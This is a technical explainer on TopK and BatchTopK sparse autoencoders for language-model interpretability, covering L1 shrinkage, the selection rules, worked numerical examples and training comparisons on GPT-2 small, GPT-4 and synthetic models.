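# TopK and BatchTopK sparse autoencoders: setting the number of active latents directly

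## What a sparse autoencoder does and why its sparsity penalty causes trouble

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It approximates each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary of thousands or millions. Researchers hope that each direction stands for something a person can recognise. Early SAEs for language models kept these sums short by adding a term called the L1 penalty to the training loss. TopK and BatchTopK SAEs drop the penalty and set the number of directions directly. TopK fixes the number for each snapshot, while BatchTopK fixes the average over a batch.

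### Activation vectors and overlapping features

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it produces a list of numbers for every token, called the activation vector, which the next layer takes as input. The vector has 512 entries in the open model Pythia-70M and 1,024 in Pythia-410M, the two models that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) mainly studied in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*.

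Reading the vector one number at a time mostly fails. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a single neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, so no one label fits it. The usual explanation is superposition. A feature here is a concept that the studied network itself represents, such as "this text is in French". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions if each feature gets a direction in the activation space instead of its own neuron. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions. With more than 512, some directions must overlap, and a reading along one of them picks up a little of the others.

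The overlap does little harm as long as few features are present at once. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three feature directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If one feature is active at strength t, the readings along the three directions are t, −t/2 and −t/2. The negative readings are crosstalk, and setting them to zero recovers all three feature values exactly from the vector's two coordinates. If all three features are active at equal strength, their vectors cancel, and no method can distinguish the result from an input with no features. An SAE relies on a real network using only a few of its many directions on any one token, so that a cut-off can remove the crosstalk.

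### The encoder and the decoder

Write x for an activation vector with d entries. The SAE has n hidden units, or latents, and n is usually much larger than d. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the standard design as

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}(x - b_{pre}) + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{pre}$$

The first line is the encoder. It subtracts a learned vector $b_{pre}$, which is near the centre of the data, from x and multiplies the difference by a matrix with one row per latent. Each row gives a score for how far x points in the direction that latent responds to. Adding the latent's bias from $b_{enc}$ gives its pre-activation, and ReLU sets every negative pre-activation to zero. The result is z, the list of latent activations.

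The second line is the decoder. Each latent has one column of $W_{dec}$, which is a direction in the activation space. The decoder multiplies each direction by its latent's activation, sums the results and adds $b_{pre}$ back to give the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The n columns together are the dictionary, and n is its width. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons, and Gao and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 16 million latents on GPT-4.

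Many papers use "feature" both for the latent and for the concept inside the network, although the two often match only loosely. Cunningham and colleagues found a latent that was active only on apostrophes, but not on all of them, because two other latents were active on those in words like "I'll" and "don't". Counting latents is therefore a poor way to count features. Shi and colleagues point to a warning in the release notes for Gemma Scope, a public collection of more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, that 30 million latents would not prove that there are 30 million features.

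### How researchers measure an SAE

L0 measures sparsity as the number of latents with a nonzero activation on a token, usually averaged over many tokens. Reconstruction quality has two common measures, normalised MSE and downstream loss. Normalised MSE is the squared error $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$, averaged over the data and divided by the error of always predicting the mean activation, so 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than predicting the mean. Downstream loss is the language model's next-token prediction loss when $\hat{x}$ replaces $x$, often reported as an increase over the loss of the unmodified model. The two measures can disagree because an error of a given size affects the model's predictions more in directions the model relies on.

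Downstream loss also looks very different depending on what it is compared with. When Gao and colleagues put the reconstructions of their 16-million-latent SAE into GPT-4, the SAE scored 98.2% against a baseline that replaces the activations with zeros, which does so much damage that almost any SAE scores well by comparison. The same loss matched that of a language model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute.

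A dead latent is one that has not activated for a long stretch of training, often 10 million tokens. It uses memory and computation but contributes nothing. In one SAE that Anthropic trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, only about 12 million of the 34 million latents were alive.

None of these measures shows that the latents are meaningful. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with a single active latent could reconstruct every vector perfectly by having a direction for each one, but would reveal no structure.

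### What the L1 penalty costs

If training minimised only the reconstruction error, nothing would keep the number of active latents small. The original recipe of Bricken and colleagues therefore adds a second term:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

Here $\|z\|_1$ is the sum of the latent activations, which are never negative, and λ is a coefficient the researcher chooses before training. Cunningham and colleagues used the same kind of loss.

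The quantity of interest is L0, the number of active latents, but gradient descent can't minimise it directly because a small change in an activation, such as from 0.50 to 0.49, leaves the count the same. The sum of the activations, L1, does change, so it is used as a substitute. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), an audit of SAE latents, describes L1 as the convex relaxation of an L0 problem that is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method of solving it exactly is known. L1 is only a loose substitute, since one latent at 1.0 and ten latents at 0.1 incur the same L1 penalty, though L0 is 1 in the first case and 10 in the second.

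Researchers can't know in advance which L0 a given λ will produce, so they train several SAEs, measure the L0 of each and try again. Gao and colleagues swept five values of λ between 0.0017 and 0.017, along with four learning rates, for their penalty-based baseline on GPT-2 small, an OpenAI language model from 2019. They trained for eight epochs of 6.4 billion tokens. They still couldn't get the baselines to a chosen L0, so they had to interpolate between runs to compare methods at an L0 of 128.

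The penalty also distorts the activations themselves. Consider an SAE with a single latent whose decoder direction has length one, and an input that contains the matching feature at strength a. If the latent's activation is z, the loss is

$$(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$$

Its slope with respect to z is −2(a − z) + λ, which is zero at

$$z = a - \lambda/2$$

With a = 1.0 and λ = 0.4, the loss is lowest at z = 0.8. The correct activation, z = 1.0, has no reconstruction error but a penalty of 0.40. At z = 0.8, the error is 0.04 and the penalty is 0.32, a total of 0.36, so training settles there. L0 is 1 in both cases, so the penalty makes the SAE less accurate without making it sparser. Researchers call this systematic underestimation of activations shrinkage.

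The amount lost, λ/2, does not depend on a, so weak features lose the largest share of their strength. With the same λ, a feature at strength 5.0 comes out as 4.8, one at 0.3 comes out as 0.1, and anything below 0.2 vanishes. Wright and Sharkey (2024) made this argument for language-model SAEs in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* and noted the similarity to the Lasso, a regression method with an L1 penalty whose shrinkage statisticians have known about since the 1990s. In their Pythia-70M experiments, reconstructions were too short in most layers. The one-latent calculation also implies that a feature's frequency should not affect its shrinkage, but in their measurements it did. The calculation explains the direction of the bias well, but it ignores the interference between features that occurs in real SAEs.

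Scaling the activations back up after training with the penalty helps, but probably not enough. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues argue that an SAE trained under L1 may also have learned worse encoder and decoder directions, which rescaling can't fix. Their ablation supports this. According to Shi and colleagues' summary, most of the improvement from gated SAEs comes from better directions, and only a small part comes from removing shrinkage alone.

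### Why the decoder needs a fixed scale

The L1 penalty can fall without the latents becoming any sparser. Suppose a latent has activation 0.8 and a decoder direction of length 1. If the activation is divided by 100 and the direction is made 100 times longer, their product is unchanged, and so is the reconstruction. The latent is still active, so L0 is also unchanged, but the penalty falls from 0.32 to 0.0032. Unless the lengths of the decoder directions are constrained, training can continue this rescaling until the penalty is close to zero and no longer encourages sparsity.

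Bricken and colleagues fixed every decoder column at length one, so that the autoencoder could not lower the penalty by shrinking activations and lengthening columns to compensate. A later alternative multiplies each activation in the penalty by the length of its decoder column, so this rescaling leaves the penalty unchanged. Gao and colleagues used the fixed length for their GPT-2 small baselines and the weighted penalty for their GPT-4 baselines.

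When there is no L1 term to evade, the normalisation is optional. Gao and colleagues still kept it for their TopK SAEs because it slightly lowered the reconstruction error in a test on GPT-2 small with about 130,000 latents.

### From a penalty to a hard limit

Several remedies for shrinkage appeared in 2024. Gated SAEs (Rajamanoharan, Conmy et al., 2024) use one part of the encoder to decide which latents are active and another to estimate how strongly, and apply the L1 penalty only to the first. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) introduced JumpReLU SAEs, which give each latent a learned threshold, set pre-activations below it to zero and leave those above it unchanged.

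The idea behind TopK goes back to *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2014; first posted in 2013). Makhzani and Frey wanted to know how much sparsity could achieve by itself, without the mixture of penalties, sampling steps and activation functions used in other autoencoders of the time. Their network computes all its hidden activities, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero. It has no other nonlinearity and no sparsity penalty, and its encoder and decoder share one set of weights. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images, a simple classifier using 1,000 hidden units as input had an error rate of 1.35% at k = 25, compared with 1.95% for a denoising autoencoder, which learns by repairing corrupted inputs. The error rate rose to 1.54% at k = 40 and 2.10% at k = 10. Small values of k also produced dead units, which they addressed by starting training at a larger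 k, such as 100, and lowering it gradually.

Makhzani and Frey proved that keeping the largest scores picks out the right units if the dictionary's directions overlap little enough. The condition is

$$k\mu \le \frac{z_k}{2z_1}$$

where μ is the largest overlap between any two unit-length directions, and $z_1$ and $z_k$ are the largest and smallest of the k true activations. The guarantee does not stretch far in language models. GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, and a classical lower bound that Shi and colleagues quote puts μ at about 0.036 or more for 32,768 directions in that space. The theorem then covers at most 14 active latents, and only if all of them are equally strong. Since the condition is sufficient and not necessary, the rule may still choose well outside it, but that is a matter for experiment.

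Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, applied the hard limit to language models in June 2024. Their encoder keeps the k largest pre-activations on each token, and the main training loss is the squared reconstruction error alone. The researcher sets L0 in advance, and no penalty shrinks the remaining activations. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), a study of reasoning in language models, uses TopK SAEs specifically to avoid this shrinkage.

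Gao and colleagues also pointed out a weakness of their rule, which is that it forces every token to use exactly k latents, however much information the token carries. They thought constraining only the average number of active latents would be better. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda did this later in 2024 in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* by applying the limit to a whole batch of tokens.

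## How TopK and BatchTopK choose the active latents

TopK and BatchTopK SAEs use the standard encoder and decoder. They differ from the standard design in the step between the two, where a selection rule keeps some pre-activations and sets the rest to zero.

### TopK: a budget for each token

For every token, a TopK SAE with n latents goes through four steps:

1. Compute the list p of the n pre-activations, as in the standard design.
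2. Find the k largest entries of p.
3. Copy those k entries into z, replacing any negative one with zero, and set the other n − k entries of z to zero.
4. Decode z into the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ as usual.

The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{aux}$$

The second term is AuxK, an auxiliary loss with a small weight α that revives dead latents.

Bussmann and colleagues include an encoder bias $b_{enc}$ in their formula, while Gao and colleagues leave it out. The bias seems to matter little, because Gao and colleagues reached the same reconstruction error on GPT-2 small with and without it, though training converged slightly more slowly without it.

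The ReLU in step 3, which replaces negative entries with zero, rarely changes anything. An SAE with tens of thousands of latents usually has far more than k positive pre-activations on a token, so the k largest are all positive. Gao and colleagues include the ReLU in their code to guarantee that no activation is negative, but their training curves with and without it were indistinguishable. In a discussion on the Alignment Forum, they wrote that even the (k+1)th value, the largest one that the rule discards, is almost always well above zero.

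The ReLU would matter if a token had fewer than k positive pre-activations. With k = 2 and pre-activations (1.2, −0.3, −0.5, −0.9), a rule without the ReLU would keep −0.3 and subtract that latent's direction from the reconstruction. With the ReLU, the token uses one latent, so k is the maximum number of active latents. Some implementations apply the ReLU before the selection, as *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) does for SAEs trained on vision models. The result is the same because any zeros selected contribute nothing.

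In *AbsTopK*, Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025) object to requiring latents to be non-negative. They keep the k entries with the largest absolute values, so a single latent can be positive on "man" and negative on "woman", where an ordinary TopK SAE would need two latents.

### BatchTopK: one budget for the whole batch

The July 2024 post *BatchTopK*, which first described the rule, changes only the selection. For a batch of B tokens:

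1. Compute the pre-activations of all B tokens, which gives a table with B rows and n columns, and apply the ReLU.
2. Flatten the table into a single list of B × n numbers.
3. Keep the B × k largest numbers and set all the others to zero.
4. Restore the list to its original shape and decode each row as before.

The loss is again the squared reconstruction error, now over the whole batch, plus the same auxiliary term. The post's experiments on GPT-2 small used batches of 4,096 tokens. With 12,288 latents and k = 32, the flattened list has about 50 million entries, and the rule keeps 131,072 of them, or 0.26%. The rule does not fix how those entries are spread over the tokens, and Bussmann and colleagues found some tokens with one active latent and others with more than 80.

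Since k is an average in BatchTopK, it doesn't have to be a whole number, as long as B × k is. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) set k to 1.8 in an experiment with batches of 500 synthetic activation vectors, so BatchTopK kept 900 activations per batch. TopK can't do this, because no token can have 1.8 active latents.

Ayonrinde (2024), in *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, independently arrived at nearly the same rule as BatchTopK and called it Mutual Choice. Ayonrinde describes an SAE as having a fixed number of matches to make between tokens and latents, where the problem is to choose the matches that reduce the reconstruction error most. TopK adds the condition that every token gets the same number of matches.

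### A worked example

Suppose an SAE with four latents and k = 2 processes a batch of two tokens. Its decoder directions have length one and are mutually perpendicular, and each pre-activation equals the token's component along that latent's decoder direction. Setting a pre-activation a to zero instead of keeping it then adds a² to the squared error.

| | Pre-activations | TopK keeps | Error with TopK | BatchTopK keeps | Error with BatchTopK |
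|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 5.0, 4.0, 3.0, 0.5 | 5.0, 4.0 | 9.25 | 5.0, 4.0, 3.0 | 0.25 |
| Token 2 | 2.0, 1.0, 0.4, 0.1 | 2.0, 1.0 | 0.17 | 2.0 | 1.17 |
| Total | | 4 values | 9.42 | 4 values | 1.42 |

Both rules keep four values. TopK has to keep the 1.0 on token 2 and drop the 3.0 on token 1, while BatchTopK does the reverse and lowers the total squared error by 9 − 1 = 8. Under these ideal conditions, BatchTopK's total error can never be higher than TopK's, because BatchTopK keeps the largest values in the batch and could choose any set that TopK could. Its error on a single token can still be higher, as on token 2, where the error rises from 0.17 to 1.17, or 23% of that token's squared length.

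The advantage also depends on token 1 being the longer vector. Gao and colleagues scale every activation vector to length one before encoding it, and the *BatchTopK* post normalises its inputs in the same way. If the two tokens above had length one, their pre-activations would be about (0.71, 0.56, 0.42, 0.07) and (0.88, 0.44, 0.18, 0.04). The four largest values would then be 0.88, 0.71, 0.56 and 0.44, two from each token, so BatchTopK would choose the same latents as TopK. On normalised inputs, BatchTopK therefore gives more latents to tokens whose strength is spread over many directions, and a token's original length doesn't affect how many it gets.

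### Which weights a token changes

Write e for the error $x - \hat{x}$ on a token, $d_i$ for the decoder direction of latent i and $w_i$ for its row in the encoder. If the rule selects latent i on that token and its activation is positive, the gradients of the squared error are

$$\frac{\partial \|e\|^2}{\partial d_i} = -2\,z_i\,e, \qquad \frac{\partial \|e\|^2}{\partial w_i} = -2\,(d_i \cdot e)\,(x - b_{pre})$$

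Gradient descent therefore moves a selected latent's decoder direction $d_i$ towards the part of the input that the reconstruction missed. It raises the latent's score on similar inputs if more of $d_i$ would have reduced the error, and lowers it if less would have. The latent's entry in $b_{enc}$ changes in the same direction as the score. All these gradients are zero for an unselected latent. The shared vector $b_{pre}$ receives a gradient from every token.

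Selecting the latents contributes no gradient, because a tiny change in the weights almost always leaves the same latents selected. JumpReLU SAEs have a similar jump, and their thresholds are trained with a straight-through estimator, which substitutes an artificial gradient for the missing one. TopK and BatchTopK have no threshold to train, so ordinary backpropagation through the selected latents is enough. Makhzani and Frey already trained their k-sparse autoencoders this way.

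A latent that misses the cut on a token gets no update from that token, however close its score was. In the worked example, the third latent scores 3.0 on token 1. It gets no update from either token under TopK, but it does get one under BatchTopK. The fourth latent gets no update under either rule, and would count as dead if this continued for millions of tokens.

The zeros also save a lot of computation, because with only k nonzero activations per token, the decoder and most of the backward pass can skip nearly all of the dictionary. The encoder still has to score every latent before they can be ranked. Gao and colleagues wrote special code for these sparse operations and estimated a theoretical saving of up to a factor of six.

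### Both rules as moving thresholds

Keeping the k largest values on a token is the same as keeping every value above a suitable threshold. That threshold can be anywhere between 3.0 and 4.0 for token 1, and between 0.4 and 1.0 for token 2. Makhzani and Frey mentioned that, instead of sorting, one can adjust a threshold until only k units remain above it.

JumpReLU SAEs also keep what lies above a threshold, but theirs is the same for every token once training ends. Gao and colleagues observe that a TopK SAE without an encoder bias is equivalent to a JumpReLU SAE that sets its threshold afresh for each token so that exactly k latents are active. An encoder bias gives each latent a head start or a handicap. Latent i is then active if

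$$w_i \cdot (x - b_{pre}) > t - b_i$$

where t is the token's cut-off and $b_i$ is the latent's bias.

Despite this equivalence, whether a latent is active under TopK depends on the other latents' pre-activations as well as its own, whereas with a fixed threshold only its own matters. If the third latent's pre-activation on token 1 rose from 3.0 to 4.5, TopK would switch off the second latent, even though its pre-activation stayed at 4.0. *SplInterp* (2025) describes this difference geometrically. Under either rule, the inputs that share one set of active latents form a convex region, but the boundaries come from different comparisons. JumpReLU compares each of the n latents with its threshold. TopK compares every selected latent with every unselected one, which makes k(n − k) comparisons, or about a million for k = 32 and 32,768 latents.

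BatchTopK has one cut-off for the whole batch, between 1.0 and 2.0 in the example, so with a batch of one token it is the same as TopK. The *BatchTopK* post describes the cut-off as an estimate of a quantile. If k of n latents should be active on average, the right cut-off is the value that a fraction k/n of all pre-activations exceed, and each batch gives a slightly different estimate of that value. The estimate should vary less between large batches of tokens from many different texts than between small or uniform ones.

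Because the cut-off comes from the whole batch, a token's code depends on the other tokens in it. Token 2 keeps one latent when batched with token 1, two with a copy of itself, and three with a faint token whose pre-activations are (0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05), although token 2's activation vector is the same in each case. This is tolerable in training, where the batches are large and mixed, but the post calls it "a bit icky" for later use. Someone studying a single sentence would get different latents depending on what else they ran alongside it. The usual remedy is to replace the rule after training with a fixed threshold estimated from many batches.

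Latents also compete across the batch. A latent with large values on many tokens can take up much of the budget and crowd out weaker latents that may be more informative. *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs* (Oozeer, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) calls this an "activation lottery". Its variant of BatchTopK scores every latent over the batch, keeps only the highest-scoring ones as candidates, and applies BatchTopK to those. If it keeps all latents, it is the same as ordinary BatchTopK.

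### The price of an active latent

Constrained optimisation helps explain why a shared cut-off gives a smaller total error in the example. Ignoring the bias, both methods would ideally choose the codes $z_1, \dots, z_B$ that minimise the total squared error of the batch. TopK requires $\|z_i\|_0 = k$ for every token i, where $\|z_i\|_0$ is the token's L0, while BatchTopK requires only that the average L0 be k.

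A Lagrange multiplier turns such a requirement into a term of the objective, with a weight set so that the requirement holds at the solution. TopK has B requirements and so needs B weights:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{B} \Big( \|x_i - W_{dec}\,z_i\|^2 + \lambda_i\,(\|z_i\|_0 - k) \Big)$$

BatchTopK has one requirement and needs one:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{B} \Big( \|x_i - W_{dec}\,z_i\|^2 + \lambda\,(\|z_i\|_0 - k) \Big)$$

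Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) draw this contrast in an appendix to *Priors in Time*. Their TopK term squares each token's deviation from k, which expresses the same requirement.

An additional active latent on token i is worth having only if it reduces the squared error by more than the multiplier $\lambda_i$. With perpendicular directions, a latent with activation a reduces the error by a², so it stays active if a is above $\sqrt{\lambda_i}$, which is the cut-off from before. (Zhu and colleagues, who prove a general version, halve the squared error and so get $\sqrt{2\lambda}$.) Under TopK, $\lambda_1$ lies between 9 and 16, and $\lambda_2$ between 0.16 and 1. These are ranges because the number of latents can only change in whole steps. Since $\lambda_1$ is at least nine times $\lambda_2$, giving token 1 one more latent and token 2 one fewer lowers the total error. Under BatchTopK,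 both tokens have the same multiplier, between 1 and 4, and no such exchange would lower the error further.

The same description fits the L0 penalty of JumpReLU SAEs, except that there the researcher chooses λ and finds out afterwards how many latents are active. With BatchTopK, the researcher sets that number and the data then determine λ, which the training code never computes.

A formula in the appendix of *Priors in Time* is misleading because its BatchTopK term puts absolute-value bars around each token's deviation from k, which would penalize every deviation. BatchTopK only requires an average of k active latents per token across the batch, so one token can have k + 10 and another k − 10.

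### What kind of data each rule suits

Lubana and colleagues interpret these objectives probabilistically. Minimising a squared error plus a penalty is equivalent to finding the most probable code under some prior belief about codes. For TopK, the prior is that exactly k latents are active on every token, with all sets of k equally likely. For BatchTopK, the number of active latents may vary from token to token, with an average of k. Under both priors, codes are independent across tokens and have the same distribution at every position in the text.

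Lubana and colleagues found that the intrinsic dimension of activations in two language models, roughly the number of independent directions of variation in the data, rose steadily with the token's position in the text. The preceding 500 tokens also accounted for up to 80% of the variance in a token's activation vector. The rise in dimension is especially a problem for TopK, which gives the 500th token of a text the same number of latents, k, as the fifth. It is less of a problem for BatchTopK because, although the prior doesn't include a trend with position, later tokens get more latents if more of their pre-activations are above the shared cut-off.

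TopK also makes assumptions about geometry. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes TopK as a projection that returns the vector closest to the pre-activations among all non-negative vectors with at most k nonzero entries. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026) points out that this restricts the concepts an SAE can represent to that set of vectors. JumpReLU requires only that the values be non-negative and doesn't limit how many are nonzero.

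Hindupur and colleagues use the projection to work out which inputs can activate a given latent. For ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, these are all the inputs on one side of a flat boundary. For TopK, they form a union of pyramid-shaped regions, so TopK separates concepts by angle. If the biases are zero, for example, doubling an activation vector doubles all its pre-activations without changing their order, so TopK chooses the same latents. Separating by angle lets TopK distinguish some concepts that no flat boundary can. But its fixed k suits concepts that all take up the same number of dimensions. Hindupur and colleagues give the days of the week as a counterexample, since language models place them on a circle in two dimensions, while other concepts need only a single direction.

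They did not analyse BatchTopK, but their reasoning also applies to it. BatchTopK uses the same cut-off for every token in a batch, so within that batch it behaves like JumpReLU. It can use more latents for concepts with more dimensions, but it loses TopK's ability to separate concepts by angle, at least where the input vectors differ in length.

### What the selection rule leaves open

This analysis treats the pre-activations as fixed. In training, gradient descent adapts the encoder that produces them to the selection rule, so a TopK encoder may learn to produce pre-activations that suit a fixed number of active latents per input. We therefore can't use the figures of 9.42 and 1.42 to predict how much BatchTopK reduces error on a real model.

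Assuming perpendicular directions is also a large simplification. Both rules rank latents by pre-activation, on the assumption that a larger value contributes more to the reconstruction. Ayonrinde calls this the Monotonic Importance Heuristic, and it can fail when directions overlap. Suppose an input contains direction $d_1 = (1, 0, 0)$ at strength 3 and direction $d_3 = (0, 1, 0)$ at strength 2, and the dictionary also has $d_2 = (0.8, 0, 0.6)$, which the input does not contain. If the encoder rows equal the decoder directions, the scores are 3.0 for $d_1$, 2.4 for $d_2$ and 2.0 for $d_3$. The score for $d_2$ is entirely crosstalk, its 0.8 overlap with $d_1$ multiplied by 3. With k = 2, TopK keeps $d_1$ and $d_2$, and the squared error is 9.76. Keeping $d_1$ and $d_3$ would have reconstructed the input exactly.

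Classical methods for this problem choose latents over several rounds, correcting for such overlaps between rounds. Makhzani and Frey, and later Zhu and colleagues, derive the TopK encoder as the first round of such a method, with learned weights meant to compensate for the missing rounds. The derivation does not establish how well the learned weights do this on a given language model.

Even when an SAE selects the best latents for every token, the wrong dictionary can give the lowest reconstruction error. In a simple example, k is 1 and there are two perpendicular features, f₁ and f₂, which always have strength 1 when present. Half of all tokens contain only f₁, and the other half contain both. A dictionary with one latent for each feature loses one feature on every token that contains both, so its average squared error is 0.5. Replacing the f₂ latent with one that points halfway between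 f₁ and f₂ reduces the error to zero, but leaves the SAE without a latent for f₂. On tokens with both features, the mixed latent scores 1.41 and the f₁ latent scores 1, so the SAE selects the mixed latent and reconstructs the input exactly. On tokens with only f₁, the f₁ latent scores 1 and the mixed latent scores 0.71, so the SAE selects the f₁ latent and the reconstruction is again exact.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that, in a model with correlated features, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the expected squared error if k is below the true average number of active features. Gradient descent therefore moves away from the correct dictionary even if training starts there. Nobody knows the true number for a real language model, and neither TopK nor BatchTopK provides a way to find it.

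## Training comparisons of TopK with penalty-based autoencoders

How much a hard limit improves on a penalty depends on what the encoder and decoder learn under each, so researchers have to train both kinds of SAE and compare them at the same L0. Gao and colleagues made this comparison when they applied TopK to language models in 2024.

### The comparison on GPT-2 small and GPT-4

"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" used activation vectors from layer 8 of the 12 layers in GPT-2 small and from a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4. These layers were chosen to be late enough to contain many features but not yet specialised in predicting the next token. The texts were only 64 tokens long.

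Gao and colleagues compared TopK with the standard ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty, the gated SAE, and ProLU, an activation function that Glen Taggart proposed in 2024. Like JumpReLU, ProLU sets values below a learned threshold to zero and needs an artificial gradient to train that threshold. All three alternatives have a penalty coefficient that had to be tuned. For ReLU, Gao and colleagues tried five coefficients and four learning rates. For the other two, they tried five coefficients between 0.001 and 0.02 (gated) and six between 0.0005 and 0.02 (ProLU), each with three learning rates, and trained for six epochs of 6.4 billion tokens. They also tried two versions of the ProLU gradient, one of which never produced an SAE with more than 25 active latents, even at the smallest coefficients.

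Gao and colleagues reinitialised the dead latents of their GPT-2 baselines four times during training. The baselines generally ended with no more dead latents than the TopK SAEs, so dead latents can't explain TopK's advantage.

With 32,768 latents on GPT-2 small, TopK had a lower normalised MSE than ReLU and ProLU autoencoders at the same L0, but was comparable to gated SAEs. Gated SAEs are trained with an L1 penalty on the part of the encoder that selects latents, so an autoencoder trained with a penalty can reconstruct about as well as TopK.

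Gao and colleagues then held L0 at 128 and varied the width. The error fell faster with width for TopK than for ReLU, so the gap between them grew. They estimated the baseline values at an L0 of 128 by interpolating linearly between neighbouring runs on logarithmic axes. This is reasonable for a smooth curve, but it makes small differences between methods hard to trust.

TopK's advantage was larger on downstream loss than on MSE. With 131,072 latents on GPT-2 small, it had the best trade-off between downstream loss and L0 of all the methods, including gated SAEs. At an L0 of 128, TopK reconstructions harmed the model's predictions less than those of a baseline with the same MSE. TopK's errors must have fallen more in directions that affect the predictions less, though the comparison doesn't explain why. The GPT-4 runs gave similar results, but Gao and colleagues were less confident in them.

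### Testing whether shrinkage is the cause

A lower error is consistent with several explanations, of which shrinkage is only one. Gao and colleagues tested it directly with a procedure they call refinement:

1. Encode a batch of tokens with a trained SAE and record which latents are active on each.
2. Freeze the decoder and these sets of active latents.
3. Adjust the values of the active latents by gradient descent to minimise the squared error, without letting any value become negative.
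4. Compare the new values with the ones the encoder gave.

If the L1 penalty has shrunk the activations, refinement should increase them. In the one-latent example with a = 1.0 and λ = 0.4, the encoder gives 0.8 and refinement brings it back to 1.0, a 25% increase.

On GPT-2 small, refinement raised the activations of ReLU SAEs on average. It changed the activations of TopK SAEs less, and raised them about as much as it lowered them. This is good evidence that shrinkage occurs under L1 and that TopK avoids it.

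Refinement also lowered the reconstruction error and the downstream loss of both kinds of SAE, but it closed only part of the gap between them. The rest must come from something the procedure holds fixed, either the choice of latents or the decoder directions. The earlier crosstalk example shows how the choice of latents can limit refinement. TopK selected $d_1$ and $d_2$ for an input made of $d_1$ and $d_3$, with a squared error of 9.76. Refinement would set the activation of $d_2$ to zero and lower the error to 4, but it could not add $d_3$, and adding $d_3$ would have removed the error entirely.

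The July 2026 audit of SAE latents, *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, repeated the test on a small synthetic model. The model compresses 32 features into 8 dimensions, and each feature is present on 5% of inputs. During training, it dropped the 10 least important features and represented the other 22 well. The audit trained L1 and TopK SAEs with 128 latents on these 8-dimensional vectors, using three random seeds for each setting. A feature counts as recovered if its absolute cosine similarity with some decoder direction is at least 0.90.

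| SAE | L0 | Squared error | Share of the 22 features recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, λ = 0.1 | 4.4 | 0.0143 | 0.77 |
| TopK, k = 4 | 4.0 | 0.0106 | 1.00 |
| L1, λ = 0.03 | 7.9 | 0.0052 | 0.27 |
| TopK, k = 9 | 9.0 | 0.0006 | 0.23 |
| L1, λ = 0.003 | 14.7 | 0.0031 | 0.15 |
| TopK, k = 13 | 12.9 | 0.0003 | 0.11 |

At an L0 of about 4, refinement raised the L1 SAE's activations by 22.5% on average and changed the TopK SAE's activations by −0.05%, which is indistinguishable from zero. It reduced the L1 SAE's error by 91.2% and the TopK SAE's error by 64.8%. So much of the TopK SAE's error came from imprecise activations, even without shrinkage.

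If those percentages hold for the average errors in the table, the refined L1 SAE would have an error of about 0.0013 and the refined TopK SAE about 0.0037. Shrinkage would then more than account for TopK's advantage in reconstruction, unlike on GPT-2 small. One possible reason is that the inputs contain only 1.6 features on average, and the number varies between inputs. An L1 SAE can use more latents on inputs with more features, while TopK must use four on every input.

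### The role of the activation function

In a ReLU SAE, the encoder bias can lower activations, as the L1 penalty does. Suppose a latent's score is 1.0 when its feature is present and 0.4 from crosstalk when it is absent. The encoder needs a bias of −0.4 to remove the crosstalk, but this bias also lowers the correct activation from 1.0 to 0.6. TopK can discard the 0.4 and leave the 1.0 unchanged.

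An experiment by Yin, Townsend and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*, suggests that this matters a great deal. They took released SAEs, replaced the activation function with a trainable curve shared by all latents, and trained all the weights further on 20.5 million tokens. Their loss penalised departures from the original L0 and had no L1 term.

On layer 8 of Pythia-160M, with 4,096 latents, the released ReLU SAE had a squared error of 0.0368 at an L0 of 44, and the TopK SAE had 0.0250 at an L0 of 40. The trainable activation function closed about 80% of that gap. It started as ReLU and developed a steep rise at zero, so any active latent has a substantial activation.

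Yin and colleagues also ran a control with the same further training but an unchanged ReLU. At an L0 of about 122, its error fell only from 0.0260 to 0.0254, compared with 0.0169 when the activation function could change. Dropping the L1 term therefore helped little while the ReLU was kept. But the further training was only about 4% as long as the original, and a ReLU SAE trained without L1 from the start might do better.

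### Whether the latents are easier to explain

Gao and colleagues also checked whether simple text patterns could predict when a latent is active. They used an improved version of Neuron to Graph, which automatically builds short token patterns with wildcards. It takes up to 16 examples on which the latent is active, cuts each to the shortest ending that still activates the latent at half strength or more, and tests which of the remaining tokens it can replace with wildcards. Recall is the share of the latent's activations that the patterns predict, and precision is the share of predicted activations that occur.

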